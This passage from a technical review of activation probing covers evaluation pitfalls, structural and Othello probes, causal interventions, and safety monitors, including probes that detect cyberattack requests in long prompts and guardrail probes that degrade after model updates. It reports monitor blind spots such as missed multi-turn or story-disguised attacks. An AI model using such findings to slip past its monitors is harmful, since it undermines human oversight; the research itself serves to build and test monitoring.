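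The second probe's success is weaker evidence than the first probe's failure. All of its ordinary-use prompts came from ShareGPT and its test prompts came from other sources, so it could have learned to recognise ShareGPT's content. It was also trained and evaluated on prompts from the same four groups. When the study applied both probes to 920 test prompts from the safety benchmarks AdvBench and HarmBench, neither labelled any of them as tests. Varying format and context separately removed one shortcut, but the probe would have to succeed on prompts from entirely new sources to show that it detects tests in general.

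Different types of probe can all rely on the same superficial cue, so agreement between them doesn't show that a result will hold on other data. In *False Sense of Security* (2025), every classifier detected malicious prompts with 99% accuracy on familiar data, but accuracy fell to about 23–30% on cleaned datasets designed to test for superficial patterns.

### Choosing the best of many settings

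Trying many layers and settings inflates the best score. Suppose a model has 32 equally good layers, each with a true accuracy of 70%, and the test set has 200 examples. The standard error of each score is

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 200) ≈ 3.2 points.

If the layers' errors were independent, the best of the 32 layers would score about 77% on average. Trying four pooling methods and three penalties at each layer would give 384 settings, and the best would score about 80%. With 2,000 test examples, the best of the 32 layers would score only about 72%. The inflation is smaller in practice, because neighbouring layers tend to make the same errors.

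*Which Leakage Types Matter?* (Roth, 2026) measured such effects on 2,047 tabular datasets with a median of about 1,900 rows. Using test scores to choose between configurations raised the reported AUROC by an average of 0.040. Reporting the best of ten random seeds raised it by 0.045, though this effect disappeared by 5,000 rows. Standardising the data before splitting them changed AUROC by at most 0.005. Roth did not test activations, so these figures are only a guide, but they suggest researchers should worry more about selection than standardisation.

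Researchers should use validation data to choose every setting, including the layer. *lmprobe*'s layer-sweep example uses the test prompts to find the best layer, so anyone who copies it needs a third set of prompts for the final score. If there are too few examples for three sets, cross-validation can be used both to choose the settings and to estimate the final score. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) divides the data into three parts, chooses the layer for each part using the scores on the other two, and averages the results. With twelve candidate layers, simply taking the highest layer's score gave a result only 0.001 to 0.019 higher than this method did. The best validation method depends on the size of the dataset. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) leaves out two examples at a time for training sets of 4 to 12 examples, uses six-fold cross-validation for sets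 of up to 128, and holds out 20% of larger sets.

Another problem is that a random split can put related examples in both the training and test sets. Grouped splits prevent this. In *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026), the dataset contained pairs of nearly identical texts with opposite labels. Under a random split, a test text's near-duplicate was often in the training set, and the probe gave the test text the near-duplicate's label. Accuracy at one layer was 24%, far below chance, compared with 56% when each pair was kept on the same side of the split. This kind of leakage more often raises a score, for example when related texts share a label, but it can also be harmless. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), keeping all versions of a maths problem together changed one model's AUROC from 0.995 to 0.996.

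*Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses* combines both precautions. It cross-validates each model's probe with functions grouped by project, then tests the probe on 152 functions from other projects. Devstral and Llama-3.1 8B tied for the highest AUROC in cross-validation (0.846) but had the lowest on the held-out functions (0.771 and 0.787). The other three models' AUROCs changed by less than 0.02. On real vulnerabilities of types absent from training, the probes rated the vulnerable function above its repaired version in 61–67% of pairs. This is better than the 50% expected by chance, but a much weaker signal than the cross-validation scores suggested.

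### A checklist in order

The order matters because an error in the first steps makes the later ones meaningless. The final test set should stay untouched until step 7. Testing whether the model uses the property is a separate task that requires changing its activations.

| Step | Sign of a problem |
|---|---|
| 1. Inspect the tokens and activations of a few texts. | The text has an extra start token, or two libraries give different vectors. |
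| 2. Keep related examples together and set aside a final test set. | A random split gives a much higher or lower score than a grouped one. |
| 3. Shuffle the labels and rerun everything, including the choice of settings. | The score on unseen data is clearly above or below chance. |
| 4. Run the surface baselines on the same splits. | Text length, word counts or character sequences score about as well as the probe. |
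| 5. Repeat the experiment on networks with random weights. | The trained network's score is within the range of the random ones. |
| 6. Change the type of probe, the pooling and the amount of training data. | The models change places, or the gap between them changes sign from one sample to another. |
| 7. Fix all the settings and score the probe once on the final test set. | The score falls well below the validation score. |
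| 8. Test on new sources, including examples in which the suspected cue and the label disagree. | The probe follows the cue, or works only on the sources it trained on. |

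## When to build an analysis for one model or question

A probe can pass every step of that checklist and still measure the wrong thing, because the steps work only if the researcher has already chosen the right labels and kind of probe. Researchers have three main reasons to leave the general pipeline. The property may have a structure that a classifier cannot express, the researcher may want to know what the model uses, or the probe may have to work under conditions that standard probes cannot handle.

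### Syntax trees as distances between words

A parse tree links each word of a sentence to the word it depends on. In Hewitt's example from the blog post *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, "The chef who went to the store was out of food", one link joins "chef" to "was", but the path from "store" to "was" has four links, even though the two words are adjacent. A tree does not fit the format of one vector and one label per example, so in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, Hewitt and Manning (2019) looked for the tree in the distances between the words' activations.

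Let d(i, j) be the number of links on the path between words i and j. These numbers determine the tree, because the pairs with d = 1 are its links. To see how vectors could store them, suppose every link has its own direction, all the directions are perpendicular, and each has length 1. Let a word's vector x_i be the sum of the directions on the path from the top of the tree to that word. When we subtract one word's vector from another's, the shared part of the two paths cancels, which leaves one direction (with a plus or minus sign) for each link between the words. By Pythagoras' theorem,

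‖x_i − x_j‖² = d(i, j).

The square is necessary because ordinary distances can't equal the number of links when a word has three neighbours in the tree. Each neighbour would have to be 1 from the word and 2 from the other neighbours, so the word would lie exactly halfway between any two of them. The second and third neighbours would then both be directly opposite the first, at the same point instead of 2 apart. Hewitt and Manning found that squared distances worked better in practice and left the reason open, and this geometry is one possible explanation.

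Activations contain much besides syntax, so the probe learns a matrix B that picks out the relevant part. Substituting x_i = Bh_i gives

‖B(h_i − h_j)‖² = (h_i − h_j)ᵀBᵀB(h_i − h_j).

Training adjusts B to minimise the average of

|d(i, j) − ‖B(h_i − h_j)‖²|

over all pairs of words in each sentence. For a new sentence, the researcher computes all the distances and connects the words with the tree that has the smallest total distance. The score is the share of correct links. The tree has no directions yet, so a second probe predicts each word's depth from ‖Bh_i‖², and the deeper word of a linked pair is the dependent one.

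| What the probe receives | Correct links (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing (each word linked to the next) | 48.9 |
| ELMo's word vectors, without context | 26.8 |
| The same vectors after a BiLSTM layer with random weights | 59.8 |
| ELMo, first BiLSTM layer | 77.0 |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8 |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5 |

With this probe, ELMo's first layer leads the random network by 17 points, compared with less than one point when Hewitt and Liang probed for part of speech. Accuracy stopped improving once B had 64 to 128 rows, although the activations have 768 or 1,024 dimensions, so a small part of the space is enough to recover most of the tree.

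The extra work consisted of a geometric hypothesis, a new training loss, a step that turns distances into trees, and baselines suited to trees. Hewitt and Manning concede that a deeper network would almost certainly parse more accurately from the same activations. Their probe tests the much stricter claim that a single linear map gives the correct value for every distance in every sentence.

### The Othello board

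Sometimes a standard linear probe is adequate, but the labels need to change. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board. A player flips the opponent's discs by trapping them between two of their own. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, to continue lists of moves without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, the model's top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training.

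The researchers then trained probes to predict whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time at every layer, only slightly better than linear probes trained on a network with random weights. Probes with a hidden layer reached an error rate of 1.7%, while the same probes on the random network stayed above 25%. Li, Hopkins and colleagues concluded that if the network represents the board, it does not do so in a simple linear form. A good general toolkit would have supported this conclusion, since it compares probes of different complexity and includes a random network.

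In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) changed the labels so that their probes predicted whether a disc belonged to the player whose turn it was ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours").

| Probe | Labels | Best accuracy at any layer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Empty, black, white | 75.0 |
| One hidden layer | Empty, black, white | 98.7 |
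| Linear | Empty, mine, yours | 99.6 |

The algebra is the same as in the earlier example of noun–verb agreement. Let m be +1 for one's own disc and −1 for the opponent's, and let p be +1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. A disc is black exactly when m × p = +1. A linear probe can add m and p but cannot multiply them, but a probe with a hidden layer can.

This also explains the 75% accuracy. About 53% of the squares are empty in the data of Li, Hopkins and colleagues. A probe that classified every empty square correctly but was at chance on the colour of each disc would score 0.53 + 0.47/2, or 76.5%. A researcher could have found the problem with ordinary software by training separate probes for disc colour on odd and even moves, because within each set black is either always the player to move or always the opponent.

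Nanda and colleagues also tested whether Othello-GPT uses this representation. They added the probe's "mine", "yours" or "empty" direction to the activations to change one square, then compared the model's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. When the change was a flipped disc, the model averaged 2.72 errors per position with unmodified activations and 0.10 with the direction added. The earlier method, which adjusts activations step by step using the non-linear probe, averaged 0.12 errors.

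In the second half of a game, the correct set of legal moves often appeared at an earlier layer than the complete board, so besides using the board, the model may have shortcuts that do not need all of it.

In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda says the core results took about 20 hours and the write-up took much longer. He could get the results that quickly because the original group had published its model and data. Once someone has thought of the new labels, anyone can repeat the probing with a toolkit that accepts custom labels. The finding may also extend beyond Othello-GPT. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models of different designs on Othello and report that all of them learned the board layout, with very similar features.

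### Properties that a model encodes without needing them

The structural probe shows that syntax is present in a particular form. If models rely on that form, those with better probe scores might make fewer grammatical mistakes. Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, tested this on 32 models with up to 8 billion parameters. They compared each model's structural-probe score with how often it gave a grammatical sentence a higher probability than an ungrammatical counterpart from BLiMP. The probe scores explained about 5% of the variation between models, and the relationship was not statistically significant. The models' overall BLiMP results were fairly close together, so the test could have missed a weak relationship. Even so, anyone choosing a model for its grammar should test that directly.

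In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) designed an experiment in which the probed property could not help the network with its task. The task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. From the 392,702 training pairs in a standard dataset, they kept the 69,652 in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Because tense never varied in these pairs, it could not help a network choose between the three answers. They built similar datasets in which every subject, or every object, was singular.

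For comparison, they trained the same networks on equally large samples in which the property did vary. Then they probed both versions with the same data. For a BiLSTM that averages its vectors over the sentence, the results were:

| Target property | Probe accuracy when the property varied in training (%) | When it was constant (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9 | 82.8 |
| Number of the subject | 79.5 | 78.8 |
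| Number of the object | 76.1 | 75.5 |

Much of the information that probes found came from the networks' pretrained word vectors. When Ravichander and colleagues started a BiLSTM with random word vectors instead, probing accuracy for tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. Guessing would score 50%. The probe had therefore been measuring what the pretrained word vectors contained as well as what the network had learned from the task.

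The datasets were not perfectly constant. The automatic rules that sorted the sentences agreed with the standard labels only 88% to 89% of the time, so perhaps a tenth of the sentences had the other value. This is unlikely to explain such similar scores. The greater limitation is that the method requires retraining the network on filtered data, which is easy for a BiLSTM but infeasible for most groups studying large language models.

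Amnesic probing, one of the erasure methods that Belinkov reviews, works on a finished network. The researcher trains a linear probe with direction w and removes that direction from every activation:

h′ = h − (w·h / ‖w‖²) w.

Now w·h′ = 0, so this probe can no longer detect the property. Another direction may still encode it, so the researcher trains a new probe on h′, removes its direction too, and repeats this until linear probes do no better than guessing. The researcher then runs the rest of the network on the altered activations. If its predictions worsen more than they do when the same number of random directions are removed, the network probably depended on something in the directions the probes found.

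Removing a probe's directions may also remove a different property that shares them. The method can also miss a property that the model represents non-linearly. In Othello-GPT, removing the directions of the linear black-and-white probe would probably leave "mine" and "yours" intact, and the test would wrongly suggest that the model does not use the colours of the discs.

### A probe and an intervention at the same locations

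pyvene is a library for changing a network's activations while it runs. One of its tutorials, *Causal Evaluation of Probes* by Arora (2024), directly compares a probe with a causal test. The model is Pythia-70M, which has six layers, and the texts have the form "James walked because" or "Mary walked because". The model tends to continue the first with "he" and the second with "she".

1. **Choose the names.** Arora starts with 100 male and 100 female names and keeps those that are a single token, which leaves 47 and 10.
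2. **Make pairs.** Each pair has a base text and a source text with names of different genders. Arora keeps only pairs for which the model favours the expected pronoun in both texts, and collects 100 pairs for training and 50 for testing.
3. **Train the probes.** At each layer and token position, a logistic regression predicts the pronoun from the activation.
4. **Train the interventions.** At the same locations, distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for a direction r, of length 1, that controls the pronoun. It replaces the base activation's component along r with the source's:

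   h_new = h_base + (r·h_source − r·h_base) r.

The rest of the model then runs as usual, and training adjusts r to make the source's pronoun more likely. The probe's score is its accuracy, and the intervention's score is the share of test pairs in which the model switches to the source's pronoun.

Each cell gives the probe's accuracy followed by the intervention's success rate, both in per cent. Layers count from zero.

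| Layer | Name | "walked" | "because" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 / 98 | 99 / 0 | 88 / 0 |
| 1 | 100 / 100 | 97 / 0 | 96 / 0 |
| 2 | 100 / 98 | 100 / 16 | 100 / 10 |
| 3 | 100 / 52 | 100 / 6 | 100 / 10 |
| 4 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 98 |
| 5 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 98 |

From layer 2 onwards, the probe identifies gender with 100% accuracy at all three words. In the interventions, changing gender at the name affects the pronoun in the early layers, and changing it at "because" affects the pronoun in the last two. Some of the zero effects follow from the architecture. After layer 5, no information moves between tokens, so only the activation at "because" can affect the next word, even though a probe at the name still scores 100%.

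The model may still use gender at layer 3 despite the low rates there. Changing one word's activation leaves the original gender in the other two, and the model may combine them. To test this, the researcher would have to change several positions at once.

The probe scores are also weaker evidence than they look. The dataset has only 57 names and one sentence template, so each position has at most 57 different activations. With 100 training pairs, well over 90% of the test activations are exact copies of training ones. Because each activation has 512 dimensions, a linear probe could probably learn random genders for the names nearly as well, so its selectivity would be low. Splitting the data by name would give a fairer test, but it would not change the main result, because even a perfect probe at the name in layer 5 could not show whether that activation affects the answer.

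In this small experiment, the intervention took about 12 seconds of computing time per location and the probe about 16. But the intervention takes more work to design, because the researcher needs pairs of inputs that differ in the property and an output that should change with it. For gender, that output can be "he" or "she", but no next word reveals part of speech as clearly.

*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) worked in the other direction, from a toxicity probe's score back to the computations behind it. The study broke down the processing inside Gemma-2-2B into sparse features and traced which ones contributed to the probe's score and which to the next word. Removing features that mattered only to the probe lowered its average score from 102.5 to 41.3 without changing the next word in any prompt. Removing features that mattered only to the next word changed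 that word in every prompt and hardly affected the probe.

Part of this separation comes from how the researchers chose the features, since they picked ones that contributed to only one of the two results. Removing the features that contributed to both changed the next word in 38% of prompts. The separation was also less clear for truthfulness, where removing the probe's own features changed the next word in 25% of prompts. A feature that does not affect the next word could still affect a later one. However, this kind of probe may be useful for monitoring toxic text because it can detect content that the model does not repeat.

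### Finding an attack among a million tokens

Google DeepMind's Gemini probes show how a demanding use can require a new design. A request for help with a cyberattack may take up a few lines in a prompt that also contains several code repositories. Kramár and colleagues tested probes on long harmless prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens. Training on prompts this long cost 22 times as much as training on short ones, because the activations did not fit in the processors' memory, so the team wanted a probe that could learn from short prompts and work on long ones.

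An average over tokens fails because the attack is such a small part of the prompt. Attention probes can give the relevant tokens more weight, but the weights must sum to 1, so the rest of the prompt still dilutes the signal. Suppose an attack has 20 tokens, and each gets e⁸ ≈ 2,981 times the weight of an ordinary token. The attack receives 97% of the total weight when there are 2,000 ordinary tokens, but only 6% when there are 900,000.

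Kramár and colleagues tried two replacements. Both first pass each token's activation through a small network, which gives a vector y_j for token j. MultiMax has several heads, each with its own learned direction v_h. It takes each head's highest score and adds the scores together:

score = Σ_h max_j (v_h·y_j).

Harmless tokens cannot dilute a maximum, but long prompts still cause more false alarms. The second design reduces this risk by requiring several neighbouring tokens to score highly together. It calculates an attention-weighted average within every window of 10 tokens and takes the highest result:

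score = max_t (Σ_j α_j s_j / Σ_j α_j), with j running from t − 9 to t,

where s_j is the score of token j and α_j its attention weight.

The table gives error rates in per cent. The overall error combines nine test sets and weights false alarms on ordinary requests ten times as heavily as missed attacks.

| Classifier | False alarms, long prompts | Missed attacks, long prompts | Missed attacks, short prompts | Overall error |
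|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 0.5 | 99.1 | 13.7 | 6.18 |
| Attention probe | 0.0 | 87.9 | 10.0 | 3.53 |
| MultiMax probe | 7.8 | 0.4 | 15.3 | 5.35 |
| Attention probe with 10-token windows | 1.2 | 3.0 | 8.6 | 2.64 |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 1.2 | 1.3 | 9.4 | 2.38 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.2 | 55.4 | 11.4 | 3.71 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2 | 13.4 | 16.0 | 2.21 |
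| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.7 | 6.1 | 8.6 | 2.04 |

On short prompts, the ordinary attention probe is nearly as good as the windowed one. On long prompts, the ordinary probe misses 88% of attacks and the windowed probe misses 3%, so testing only on short prompts would have hidden almost all of the benefit. The windows also matter because MultiMax, which lacks them, catches nearly every long attack but raises false alarms on 7.8% of harmless long prompts. A 20-head version of MultiMax raised them on 82%.

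In Kramár and colleagues' results table, the probe that uses windows in training and MultiMax in testing has a higher overall error (2.50%) than Gemini Flash or Pro, although they write that it outperforms all the language models. The error bars are wide, so it is fair to say that the probe does about as well as the language models at a tiny fraction of the cost. No classifier did well on every kind of input. The probe with windows missed 26% of attacks spread over several turns of a conversation and 42% of those that Gemini 2.5 Pro had disguised as stories.

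This improvement took a lot of work. Cybersecurity experts wrote and labelled prompts, including harmless ones that resemble attacks. The researchers trained each kind of probe from 100 random starting points and generated about 2,500 more designs with AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program. Most of the benefit came from the design: in typical runs, the overall error was 6.4% for the linear probe on averages and 2.5% for the best design, while choosing the best starting point typically reduced it by only 0.3 points. Ordinary attention probes performed very well in other tests, where the training data resembled the data in use, so a team with short, uniform inputs would gain little from copying the Gemini design.

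### The case against tailoring

A tailored analysis gives the researcher more ways to get a good result by chance. AlphaEvolve's early progress on the Gemini probes, for example, came partly from lucky random starts, and its final designs improved less on the test data than on the data that guided the search. Kramár and colleagues chose starting points and thresholds on validation data to guard against this. For the systems that combine a probe with a language model, however, they tried different thresholds on the test data. They judged this harmless because only one setting varied, but it still makes the best threshold's result look slightly better than it should.

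The same problem affects small academic studies. Agarwal and colleagues looked for a relationship between syntax probes and grammatical behaviour in 13 areas of grammar. They found a significant one only for words such as "himself", which must match the word they refer to. They also trained a control probe to predict how similar two words are in meaning, with no information about syntax. This probe correlated strongly with performance on irregular word forms, another of the areas. A single correlation is therefore weak evidence that syntax in the activations explains behaviour. A study of only words such as "himself", with no control probe, could have reported that syntax probes predict behaviour.

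Results from tailored analyses are also hard to compare. BERT-large's 82.5% of correct links, Othello-GPT's 0.10 errors per position and the Gemini probe's 2.64% overall error are not on a common scale. The Gemini figure also depends on private prompts and on error weights chosen for one company's needs. Giving missed attacks more weight could change the order of the classifiers. Researchers can reduce the problem by reporting an ordinary linear probe on the same data, as Kramár and colleagues do, so that readers can tell how much the new design added.

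When an analysis is built for one model, the trained probe's weights are specific to that model, but the probe's design may work on others. Hewitt and Manning developed their hypothesis on ELMo and applied it to BERT without modification. Agarwal and colleagues later trained structural probes on 32 models, and for most of them the best layer was in the first half of the model.

### Probes after a model update

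Companies often update a model without updating its monitors, and several studies from 2026 measured how this affects a frozen probe. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026), Duan tests probes after quantisation, which stores the model's weights in fewer bits, and after additional training with LoRA or QLoRA. LoRA trains a small set of added weights to change the model's behaviour, and QLoRA does the same on a quantised model. Additional training harmed the probes' performance more than quantisation alone did.

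Duan retrained the probes on the updated activations and recovered most of the lost performance, so the information was still there, but in a different direction. For instance, if the difference between harmful and harmless activations turns by 60 degrees, a new probe can detect all of it, but the old probe detects only half, because cos 60° = 0.5.

How much an update damages a probe depends on what the update changes. In Duan's experiments, training a model to protect privacy harmed probes for private information most, while safety training left probes for refusal fairly stable. Operators therefore cannot assume that one monitor still works because another on the same model does.

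*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* reports that standard probes on Qwen2.5-3B lost about 8 to 10 AUROC points after the model was trained on refusals. The paper's own monitors, which use distances from reference examples, lost substantially less when they used one set of references for every input. A more elaborate version with local references also helped on the 3B model but made the loss worse on the 7B model.

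AUROC does not measure how a probe performs at the threshold in use. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) compares the false alarms that a fixed threshold produces on the same prompts before and after an update. In one case, the update from Qwen2.5-7B to its instruction-tuned version, the false-positive rate at the old threshold stayed within a factor of two of its earlier value, even though Das and Fioretto had found that probes lost accuracy at most layers after this update. Operators therefore need to check both measures after every update.

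These results apply to standard probes as much as to tailored ones, but tailored ones can be harder to update. A linear probe with a saved set of labelled prompts takes minutes to refit once the new activations are available. A Gemini-style probe may need another search over random starts and new thresholds, and a causal analysis has to be rerun on the new model. The team should keep the labelled prompts and the full training procedure for either kind, since the trained probe itself may soon be obsolete.

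### Standard tests for tailored questions

Researchers can standardise causal experiments in the same way as probing experiments. *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, covers four tasks and five models. One track tests how well methods find the components and connections that matter most for a task. The other tests how well they find where the model represents a given concept, much as pyvene's tutorial does for gender. Because the tasks and models are the same for every method, the results are comparable.

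DAS did best in the benchmark's track for concepts, while features from sparse autoencoders did no better than the model's individual neurons. DAS learns from examples of the concept and an autoencoder learns its features without labels, so the comparison reflects the value of supervision as well as the quality of the features. The benchmark can show which method most reliably finds the steps involved in a task, but only if researchers already have a hypothesis about those steps.

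The two approaches can also meet in a single probe. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, start with a theory of how a network stores structured information and derive ordinary linear probes from it. In this theory, each piece of content (a filler) comes with a position or function (a role). In the sequence 2, 1, 7, the fillers are the numbers and the roles are first, second and third. Every filler has a vector f and every role a vector r, and the network stores the sum of their products:

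M = f(2) r(first)ᵀ + f(1) r(second)ᵀ + f(7) r(third)ᵀ.

To read the second number, we can choose a vector u whose dot product with r(second) is 1 and whose dot product with the other two role vectors is 0. Then Mu = f(1), because the other terms disappear. In the theory, an activation h is a linear transformation of M plus an offset. A probe for the second number can therefore undo the transformation, multiply by u, and compare the result with the vector of each possible number. These steps are linear, so they combine into one matrix and one offset, which is the form of a standard linear probe.

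Zhang and McCoy fitted this structure to each network's activations, then calculated the probes from it instead of training each one separately. The calculated probes largely matched trained ones on small recurrent networks that copied or reversed sequences of six numbers, and both kinds did worse at the same positions. The match also held for six larger models on sentences such as "the actor will see the chef", with subject, verb and object as the roles.

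The structural account used one set of word vectors for both subjects and objects, which suggests that the models represent "chef" in a related way in either role. Separately trained probes do not settle whether they do. Zhang and McCoy also used the account to predict how an activation would change if one subject replaced another. Adding the predicted change affected the model's answers almost exactly as much as inserting the real activation, with a correlation of 0.9998 on OLMo-2-13B.

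So far, the evidence comes from inputs with a fixed structure. Zhang and McCoy chose the roles by hand, and every sentence had one subject, one verb and one object. For the language models, the structure explained over 60% of the variation in the activations, compared with over 90% for models built to produce text embeddings. The researchers leave sentences of varying structure, including full syntax trees, to future work.
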